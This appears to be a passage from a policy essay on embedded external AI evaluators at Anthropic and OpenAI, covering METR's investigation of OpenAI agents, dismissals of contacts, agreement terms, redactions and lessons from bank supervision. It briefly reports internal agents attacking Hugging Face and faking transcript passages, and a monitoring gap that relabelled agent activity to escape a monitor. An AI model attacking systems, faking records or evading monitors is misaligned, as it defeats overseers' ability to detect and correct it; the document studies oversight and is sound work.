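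The evidence best supports the prediction that obligation makes unwelcome findings harder to report. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI's feedback, but they stood by their conclusions.

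Investigators rarely admit this, and it matches the milder wording that researchers found in the opinions of connected Chinese auditors. But METR wanted to keep companies willing to cooperate, so the same pressure would have existed if the contact had been a stranger. The investigators still reported the main facts, including that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successfully faked passages.

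METR's silence about the dismissals could reflect the same caution, since criticising OpenAI might have lost it access. But METR's rule against comments based on non-public information could explain the silence equally well, and METR might not have known what OpenAI accused Korbak of. METR's next report on OpenAI will be better evidence. If obligation to Korbak softened the August report, the next one should be harsher now that he has gone, whereas fear of losing access would soften both.

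### Why OpenAI signed with METR again

On 16 November, OpenAI announced new agreements with METR and three other assessors, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is the main evidence that the relationship was not fragile. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR would look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. METR would set its own priorities within agreed limits. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, but it had not done so six weeks later.

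OpenAI had several reasons to sign even if it trusted METR less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly endorsed "employee-like access" for evaluators on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar promise. Ten days later, the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors' work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI therefore already had a plan for outside assessors when it dismissed METR's contact.

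Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. One of the accord's four commitments for AI companies is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, notes that the dismissals came two days after the signing. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so the accord gave METR no legal right of access, but it made it embarrassing for OpenAI to retreat completely. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI cited the accord to explain the November agreements and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

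Major news organisations had also covered the letter, which publicly warned that METR might lose its access. Leaving METR out in November would have seemed to confirm what OpenAI's former employees feared.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these pressures weaken the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks OpenAI's trust in METR is equally likely to have survived the dismissals or to have been badly damaged. The reader puts the probability of a new agreement at 0.9 if trust survived, and at 0.2 if trust was damaged and OpenAI had no outside reason to sign. Learning of the agreement then raises the probability that trust survived from 0.5 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. But if the pledges and the press would probably have made OpenAI sign anyway, the 0.2 might instead be 0.7, and the probability that trust survived would rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56.

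The second calculation may go too far, because OpenAI could have met the accord's commitment with Apollo alone and did not have to let METR examine its largest training run. Still, the agreement is much better evidence that the two organisations could continue to work together than that OpenAI's staff remained as candid as before. Public pressure can lead an executive to sign an agreement, but it does little to make an engineer mention a log that METR has not asked about.

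### How a dismissal differs from ordinary turnover

Colleagues learn little about what the company thinks of the evaluator when someone leaves for another job, but a dismissal that may concern conversations with the evaluator looks like a warning. Korbak's successor, if OpenAI appoints one, therefore has reason to be more careful than an ordinary newcomer, even without having met anyone at METR. This caution could fade once the rules are clear, but it could also last longer than a newcomer's usual reserve.

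Cause and effect may also be reversed here. The guanxi predictions concern how a departure affects the tie. If Korbak's account is right, the tie contributed to the departure, because OpenAI came to distrust him for the way he dealt with an outsider. A company may also become more secretive for other reasons, such as leaks to the press, and then both dismiss staff and restrict evaluators. In that case, the new policy would explain the change in METR's access, and Korbak's absence might have had little to do with it.

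Korbak's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Ruth left on good terms. She could spend her last fortnight introducing Daniel to her successor, and her colleagues would have no reason to fear him. But the case suggests that a contact can lose their employer's trust because of a close tie, a risk the four predictions miss.

### Who decides what an evaluator may hear

Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", since the incident had no precedent. OpenAI said its policies on sensitive information were clear. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets without having settled which secrets an investigator it has invited should see.

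Suppose Ruth's company asks Daniel to investigate an incident from one week in July. In a log from that week, he finds a reference to something the model did in May and asks Ruth what it means. She can explain it in two minutes, and without the explanation he may misread the log, but May is outside the agreed period. Her manager might see answering him as part of her job, while a lawyer might see it as an unauthorised disclosure.

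The non-disclosure agreement doesn't settle this, because it specifies what Daniel must keep secret but not what Ruth may share. The redaction right doesn't help her either, because by the time the company can redact what Daniel publishes, he already knows the information.

The company has to decide what to disclose, because the information belongs to it and any company would find it hard to admit an evaluator that could authorise disclosures to itself. But the company should name the person who decides before the work begins. Balesni's case shows why approval from senior people may not be enough. He said that he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and worked on an agreement between companies in discussion with board members and top executives. If that is true, some people at OpenAI supported the work while others later treated his contacts with outsiders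 as a reason to distrust him. Naming one approver, whose permission protects the employee afterwards, would reduce this risk.

A written record could have settled much of the dispute about METR. It would contain the policy in force on each date, a list of what Korbak could share without asking, and a log of what he shared, with whom, and who approved anything outside the list. METR could keep a matching log of what it received. Written reasons for the dismissal would then only need to cite an entry and the rule it broke. OpenAI's complaint about METR would look weak if the entry had an approval beside it, and strong if Korbak had shared the item after someone told him not to.

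CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it acted after "a thorough investigation", so the company presumably already holds some of this evidence. Checking the other complaints would require different records. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a dated ticket, and the email system may show when someone opened the message. Balesni's messages to his managers would show what they knew.

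These records could prove that a rule was broken without showing whether that was the real reason for the dismissal. To find out, someone would have to check how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule. Most of the material would be too sensitive to publish, but an outside lawyer could read it and publish a short finding. The three had addressed their letter to bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and any of these could have asked for such a review.

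Disclosure rules can also keep an evaluator from hearing some of the candid views it needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that, under the November terms, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

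Advance approval protects employees because they know which conversations the company allows. But it also discourages unplanned remarks that could help an evaluator see where to look. The company would do better to let the contact answer questions within the agreed scope freely and record the answers the same day. It could reserve advance approval for the few subjects where a leak would do serious harm, such as training methods. Ruth could then explain the entry from May as long as she revealed nothing about those subjects. If her manager objected later, they would at least both have a written record of her answer.

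## The embedded-evaluator agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator works among the company's employees, any of whom might mention a log that nobody had asked for. By the end of November, both companies had signed up their first teams. The agreements put into writing some of what Ruth and Daniel settled between themselves, such as whether he may repeat what she tells him, but leave other things to whoever holds the job.

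### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei's promise was the more detailed. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Gyges quotes, he asked every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how it trained them.

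*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei offered evaluators desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment teams. He also proposed that a company could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

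Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI as well. The phrase is vague, since an accountant and a safety researcher at the same company see very different systems. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean the access of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. They also say the company should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. This definition is useful because an evaluator can count the refusals.

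### The terms of each agreement

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (by the Japanese editor 春夏冬, 2026) reported that the team had six members and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

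Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, since METR might publish a verdict that Anthropic dislikes but have to withhold some of the evidence for it.

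OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, divide the work among four organisations:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them or their successors under control.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.
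- Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way a task is scored.

Goodfire's role differs from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the role looks much like contract work.

OpenAI also published general protocols for all four, with sections on disputes, publication and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period bars evaluators from taking certain jobs for a time after an assignment, such as jobs at the company they assessed or its competitors.

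The announcements summarise the agreements but do not give every term in full. In the table, "unconfirmed" marks a term that has no confirmed public wording, though the parties may have settled it in a contract or policy.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 6 | 6 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not in Transluce's announcement |
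| Duration | Amodei promised ongoing access; end date unconfirmed | 4 months | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; the first phase covers one training run | 6 weeks from early December; both intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's platform | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
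| Payment | No cash, under METR's policy | Unconfirmed; Apollo usually charges | Unconfirmed | No cash, under METR's policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who approves the evaluators | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI |
| Redaction rights | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
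| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, with no Anthropic veto | Two public reports | Some findings | Unconfirmed | One report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models |
| Dispute procedure | Unconfirmed | OpenAI's general protocol; details unconfirmed | As for Apollo | As for Apollo | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |
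| Cooling-off period | Unconfirmed | Covered by OpenAI's general protocol; length unconfirmed | As for Apollo | As for Apollo | As for Apollo |
| Who can end it early | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not in Transluce's announcement |

The last row matters for trust because an evaluator who expects the company to cancel may soften a report to prevent it. Both programmes began as voluntary commitments. Unless a contract provides otherwise, Gyges's objection that Anthropic can take away METR's role also applies to OpenAI and its four assessors.

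The terms are still better than those OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI's confidential information included the terms of the contract and any results the testers themselves obtained from an unreleased model.

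Under the new agreements, Apollo Research and Transluce can tell readers what conditions they worked under. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They let readers take restrictions into account when deciding how far to believe a report, though they don't give readers any of the missing evidence.

One important restriction of this kind is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were internal, so if Transluce found similar behaviour in a model that OpenAI had not released, it could not tell the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. People other than the company's managers will therefore read them, but these readers are still within OpenAI's own structure.

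### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics say that OpenAI's pilot falls well short of what Altman promised in September. Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but concluded that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge.

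The assessors' own statements support the critics. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testing needs "employee-equivalent access" to be meaningful. The title of Apollo's November announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, suggests that Apollo doesn't think it has that level of access yet.

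OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. The company also says it gives each assessor what the evaluation needs. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September, acknowledging in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay for them.

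The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but Altman promised "employee-like" access, and on any ordinary reading of that term OpenAI had not provided it by the end of November. Narrow access can still be valuable. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and decide for itself what to look for, which many of the company's own employees probably cannot do.

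It is difficult to limit what an evaluator sees on Slack because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, internal messages mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business plans. But these messages also show what employees say to each other when they are not preparing an answer for an outsider. OpenAI could open the channels of its safety and training teams to evaluators and keep the rest closed.

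An evaluator with narrow access depends more on people like Ruth. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. But it can't request transcripts it has never heard of, so its published list of refusals may be misleadingly short.

### Who may come in, and what they may repeat

OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce employee who will work on its premises. It can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Screening protects OpenAI's secrets, and it can also help the public if it catches a conflict that Transluce has missed. There is a precedent in arms control, where, as Charnock and colleagues note, states must consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to check their nuclear facilities, partly to protect industrial secrets.

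The drawback is that the company being evaluated helps choose its evaluators. OpenAI could reject a researcher who had criticised it and cite confidentiality. It might never need to, because Transluce could avoid nominating people it expected OpenAI to dislike. Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI declines, but its announcement includes no such promise about staff OpenAI rejects.

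Approving individuals makes the trust personal if the criteria are loose enough for an approver to favour people they already know. If OpenAI instead checks everyone against the same written criteria, a stranger can pass as easily as an old friend, and OpenAI is relying on the check. OpenAI could reduce the risk of favouritism by giving Transluce written reasons for any refusal, and Transluce could publish the number of refusals.

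A different rule covers Apollo's conversations with OpenAI's employees. Apollo can publish information based on them only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning the company confirms it as its own statement, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz quotes the terms).

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days in October. Apollo can look for a two-day gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records are unclear, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. The engineer may have confused a planned test with a failure, in which case asking keeps Apollo from publishing a mistake. If OpenAI attests to the remark, readers have the company's word for it, and OpenAI must answer for it even after the engineer leaves.

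But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that somebody talked about the monitor. If only four engineers knew it was off, and Apollo has permission to speak to just one of them, her managers can easily guess who it was. She may have done nothing wrong, but she has reason to worry after OpenAI dismissed METR's contact in October. She might then stop mentioning things that no record would show, and Apollo can't establish those things without her.

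OpenAI could reduce this problem by having a small office handle requests for attestation without telling the engineer's managers where the requests came from. Apollo could also send its requests in batches and include questions whose answers it already knows. Both measures would make the source harder to guess, though neither would hide it completely.

Anthropic has described a more open approach, in which embedded evaluators follow the decisions behind a model and speak directly to employees. If METR's access really is like an employee's, staff can presumably tell its team most of what they would tell a colleague. A casual remark over lunch can then lead an evaluator to a new question. This openness also helps newcomers, because employees who have never met a particular METR researcher already know that the company allows them to talk.

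The drawback for Anthropic is that it has less control over what METR learns. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may disclose more in informal conversation than through documented channels, including trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. Staff who dislike being observed may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

Open sharing also leaves more to personal ties, because people talk more to those they like even when everyone has permission to talk. Two METR researchers with identical access could gather quite different evidence if staff liked one more than the other. The difference would be smaller under OpenAI's rules, mainly because both researchers would hear less.

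### If an embedded evaluator resigns halfway

The agreements differ most clearly in what happens when an embedded evaluator leaves. If an evaluator resigns halfway through under either agreement, their employer needs a replacement, the AI company may want to vet that person, and some of what the evaluator knew will be lost.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, so in this case Daniel leaves after three. Transluce would presumably choose his successor, but OpenAI must approve embedded staff before the pilot, and Transluce's announcement includes no rule for someone who joins later. OpenAI would probably insist on approving the newcomer too, since it would make little sense to screen Daniel but not his replacement, and this would in practice give it a veto. If the check takes a week and the newcomer needs another week to learn the systems, one week of useful work remains. If OpenAI refused the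 newcomer, a second candidate would have no time left for useful work.

Daniel's successor could read his list of access requests, but it wouldn't include the request he had been about to make or the transcripts that had struck him as odd for reasons he couldn't yet explain. Transluce could avoid most of the delay by having OpenAI approve a reserve before the pilot starts and letting that person read the team's notes during the pilot.

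Apollo would lose a smaller share of its work than Transluce. Six people working for about 17 weeks provide 102 person-weeks, and the half of his time that Daniel doesn't work is 8.5 of these, or about 8 per cent. If Transluce sent two people (a hypothetical number) for six weeks, his missing three weeks would be a quarter of the total. The five remaining Apollo researchers could continue without a replacement, so a slow decision by OpenAI would hurt them less. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI approves Apollo's staff individually and so could reject a successor.

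Losing what Daniel learned in conversations with OpenAI's employees is a bigger problem for Apollo than the lost time. Apollo can still use statements that OpenAI has attested to and facts that Apollo has established itself. But an engineer's unconfirmed remark may be hard to pursue after Daniel leaves, because only he knows how sure the engineer sounded and what question prompted the remark. Apollo therefore has a good reason to seek attestations as it goes along instead of waiting until the final report.

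METR's work at OpenAI should be easier to hand over, because much of it relies on records of a single training run. A successor could sample the same checkpoints and repeat Daniel's searches, but wouldn't have his reasons for abandoning some searches and trusting others. Other METR staff know OpenAI from the Hugging Face investigation, but METR shares the details of an evaluation only with those directly involved, which would limit how much they knew about this one. The public terms don't confirm who would clear the successor or whether OpenAI could object.

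If Daniel left Goodfire, much of the analysis would remain on the software platform, and the main loss would be his working relationship with the OpenAI researchers who use the results. It is again unconfirmed who would approve his successor. A greater danger is that Daniel resigns to join OpenAI, because he may have been hoping for the job while he did the assessment.

A cooling-off period is meant to prevent this, but it only restricts individuals. A rule about Daniel's next job would not cover a purchase of his employer, Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

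Anthropic's arrangement with METR is supposed to be ongoing. If Daniel leaves after a year, the other five members of the team would stay, and METR would presumably nominate a replacement. Whether Anthropic has a formal right to reject that person is unconfirmed, but it supplies the laptops and office space and controls access to its systems, so it could delay the new person for weeks by being slow to set up an account.

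Daniel would also take more unwritten knowledge with him after a year than after three weeks. METR's short pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 gives an example of such knowledge. Charnock and colleagues explain that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's activity, so the monitor ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A successor could read about the flaw in the report, but would need time to gain the familiarity that helped METR find it.

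A long arrangement makes it easier to pass on personal trust. Daniel could work beside his successor for a month and introduce them to the engineers he relies on, as Lin could have introduced Wu to Zhao over dinner. A six-week pilot has hardly any time for this, so the successor has to rely on the written terms.

All of this assumes that Daniel leaves without sharing what he knows, some of which a competitor would pay for. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after a disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 agreements keep this clause. Charnock and colleagues suggest that strict cooling-off rules could make an embedded evaluator a smaller risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. Such rules would also stop Daniel,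 at least for a while, from using his ties at one company to gain a welcome at the next. But evaluation organizations already struggle to find qualified people, and fewer would take a job that restricts their next one.

A short clause could settle most of these questions. The evaluator's organisation would choose the successor, and the company would have five working days to object, in writing and only on grounds listed in the agreement. The organisation could publish that the company had objected. Days spent waiting for clearance would be added to the end of the assessment, so the company would gain nothing by delaying.

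The agreements provide better for a departure on the company's side, at least in one respect. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first approaches its contact person there. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, approaching the committee directly if necessary. Transluce can therefore still pursue a complaint if its contact resigns or OpenAI dismisses them.

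### The redactions in METR's November report

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

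METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On one important measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

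Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

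Because the evidence was ambiguous, METR's conclusion depends on the judgement of the few employees who saw it, which makes the redactions more serious. If the evidence had been clear, any competent reader would have reached the same conclusion, and it would matter less who had read it. The public has to trust METR as an institution, and METR has to trust those employees. If they left, their colleagues might have trouble defending the estimate.

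Anthropic does not seem to have used the redactions to hide bad news. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic let METR publish this mildly embarrassing comparison. METR's access therefore gave the public information it would not otherwise have had, even though the report was heavily redacted.

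These redactions most likely came under terms for this particular project rather than under the October agreement. METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access and about a month before Amodei's pledge, and its notice describes the right to redact any non-public information as part of "this assessment". Although the last two weeks of the work overlapped with the new arrangement, the redactions shouldn't count as evidence of how Anthropic will behave under the October terms.

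Still, narrower terms might have made little difference. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of British MPs, White (2026) explains that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. Amodei's proposed limits would allow a company to redact commercially sensitive material. They would stop a company from redacting an evaluator's findings just because it dislikes them, but they wouldn't guarantee that readers see enough evidence to judge those findings.

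The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had written to Anthropic in November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

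Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable, and a parliamentary committee may not be the safest place for its secrets. But the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, could read the unredacted report in confidence and tell the committee whether it agreed with METR's reading of the evidence.

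## Resident bank examiners: a permanent post held by changing people

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 and cited "precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Examiners have worked full time at the largest US banks for decades, and when one leaves, the bank has to deal with the replacement.

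### Legal access, agency staff and agency files

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. By law its examiners have "prompt and unrestricted access" to a bank's books and records, according to the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), a handbook for examiners. They must also be able to talk freely with the bank's staff. The right covers supervisory work of any length or scope and extends to outside firms that work for the bank. If managers delay access or discourage staff from giving it, the OCC can take enforcement action, and anyone who obstructs an examination risks criminal prosecution.

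The handbook notes that some messaging platforms are marketed as deleting messages permanently, and the OCC expects banks to use only systems that leave examiners access to the appropriate records. None of OpenAI's four assessors could read the company's Slack in November. If Daniel were an OCC examiner and Ruth worked at a bank, he would lose her advice when she resigned but keep all his access.

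The OCC, not the bank, assigns a full-time examiner-in-charge and a supporting team to each midsize and large bank. At large banks, the examiner-in-charge reports to a deputy comptroller. Examiners must pass the OCC's own certification before they can lead an examination unsupervised, and trainees can practise by leading work at small banks under a certified colleague, so the OCC has people ready to take over before anyone leaves. The OCC gets most of its money from compulsory fees on all the banks it supervises, so an examiner's salary doesn't depend on pleasing any one bank.

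A dissatisfied bank has sometimes been able to switch regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office in 2010 and made it harder for banks in trouble with one regulator to move to another.

According to the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the agency rotates examiners-in-charge "periodically to promote objectivity" and to broaden their training and expertise. Audit partners also rotate partly to promote objectivity. The successor at a bank inherits a record of the work, because the examiner-in-charge has to keep the OCC's information system up to date. Examiners need approval to change the examination plan materially, and must record their reasons in that system.

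Most of what is in these files is never published, so the public can't check an examiner's evidence, just as it can't check what Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. But the next examiner and the examiner's superiors can read the file without asking the bank. After a bank fails, investigators can use the file to find out what the agency knew.

The usefulness of files depends on what people put in them. In 2004 a US Senate subcommittee investigated Riggs Bank in Washington, which had held accounts for Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator. The subcommittee reported that the OCC's examiner-in-charge had told colleagues to keep material about these accounts out of the agency's electronic files. The examiner, who had since taken a job at Riggs, disputed giving this instruction.

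Congress responded with a cooling-off rule. A senior examiner who was responsible for a bank for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency may not work for that bank as a paid employee or consultant for a year after leaving. The rule covers only that bank and its affiliates, so an examiner can immediately join a competitor. It is also aimed at senior examiners, although a junior examiner may know just as much about a particular set of loans.

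### What went wrong with these powers in place

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest US banking groups, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to review its supervision. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), based on interviews with staff, described employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors, a search for consensus that weakened their findings, and too much deference to the banks. One employee recalled that within three weeks of starting they "saw the capture set in". Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate.

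Three weeks is hardly long enough to form a close friendship, so the employee was probably describing a habit that colleagues already had. That is a problem for anyone who relies on rotation. Kroeger found that publishing staff taught newcomers how to deal with their printers, and supervisors can teach deference in the same way, so a new examiner may inherit a lenient approach.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014.

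In one recording, supervisors discuss a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that had worried them. One suggests softening their comments so as not to discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future, even though Goldman was already legally obliged to answer their questions. The METR and Redwood investigators had a similar concern when they wrote about OpenAI's agents. A legal right of access would have removed their fear that companies might refuse to let outsiders in, but perhaps not their wish to keep staff willing to talk.

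The New York Fed rejected the criticism of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts and that she had earlier applied to work there. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 because the guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation of the kind that protects whistleblowers. The ruling did not decide whether her superiors had treated her finding fairly. The recordings are better evidence than either side's memory, but they cover only one team at one bank, Segarra chose what to record, and the journalists chose the extracts.

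In the autumn of 2013 the OCC invited foreign bank regulators to review its work. They spent just over a week interviewing its senior staff, as well as directors and managers at two large banks. According to American Banker, they concluded that the OCC should pull resident examiners out of the largest banks. The OCC later moved some of these examiners to its own offices.

This did not end the full-time assignments. An examiner can work on a single bank all year from a desk elsewhere, with the same legal access, and eat lunch with other examiners. Examiners who work elsewhere do overhear less, and that may be a bigger loss for AI evaluators, because it is less clear in advance what evaluators should ask for. METR's team could divide its week between Anthropic and an office of its own, away from the company staff at Constellation.

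The cooling-off rule has not stopped people from using old ties at a new employer either. Rohit Bansal left the New York Fed for Goldman in 2014 and obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague who was still at the Fed. Goldman was advising a bank that Bansal had helped supervise. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York's state regulator and later $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. The case fits well with the prediction that trust travels with the person who leaves, because the colleague still trusted Bansal after he had given up his post.

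Even an orderly handover can slow supervision. Silicon Valley Bank grew so fast that the Federal Reserve moved it in 2021 to a programme for larger banks, with a new team of supervisors. The Fed's review, published after the bank failed in March 2023, found that the new team needed considerable time to make its first assessments. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but were slow to force the bank to fix them, partly because they kept gathering evidence and seeking agreement among themselves. Beim had criticised the same search for consensus in New York in 2009.

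### Studies of changing supervisors

These cases can't show how often supervisors are too lenient, because nobody holds an inquiry into a bank that did well. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) offers a better test by comparing ratings of the same bank under two supervisors. This is possible because a federal and a state agency take turns examining many state-licensed banks, on a schedule the banks can't influence.

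Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these cuts when their turn came to examine the banks. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. The difference had more to do with the weight state agencies gave to the local economy and, to some extent, with their smaller resources.

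Because the agencies took turns supervising the same banks, the study could detect a difference between them that would have been hidden under a single supervisor. AI companies could similarly have two evaluators take turns with successive models, though a new model differs from the last one much more than a bank usually changes in a year. The study compares agencies, so it can't show what happens when one agency replaces an individual examiner.

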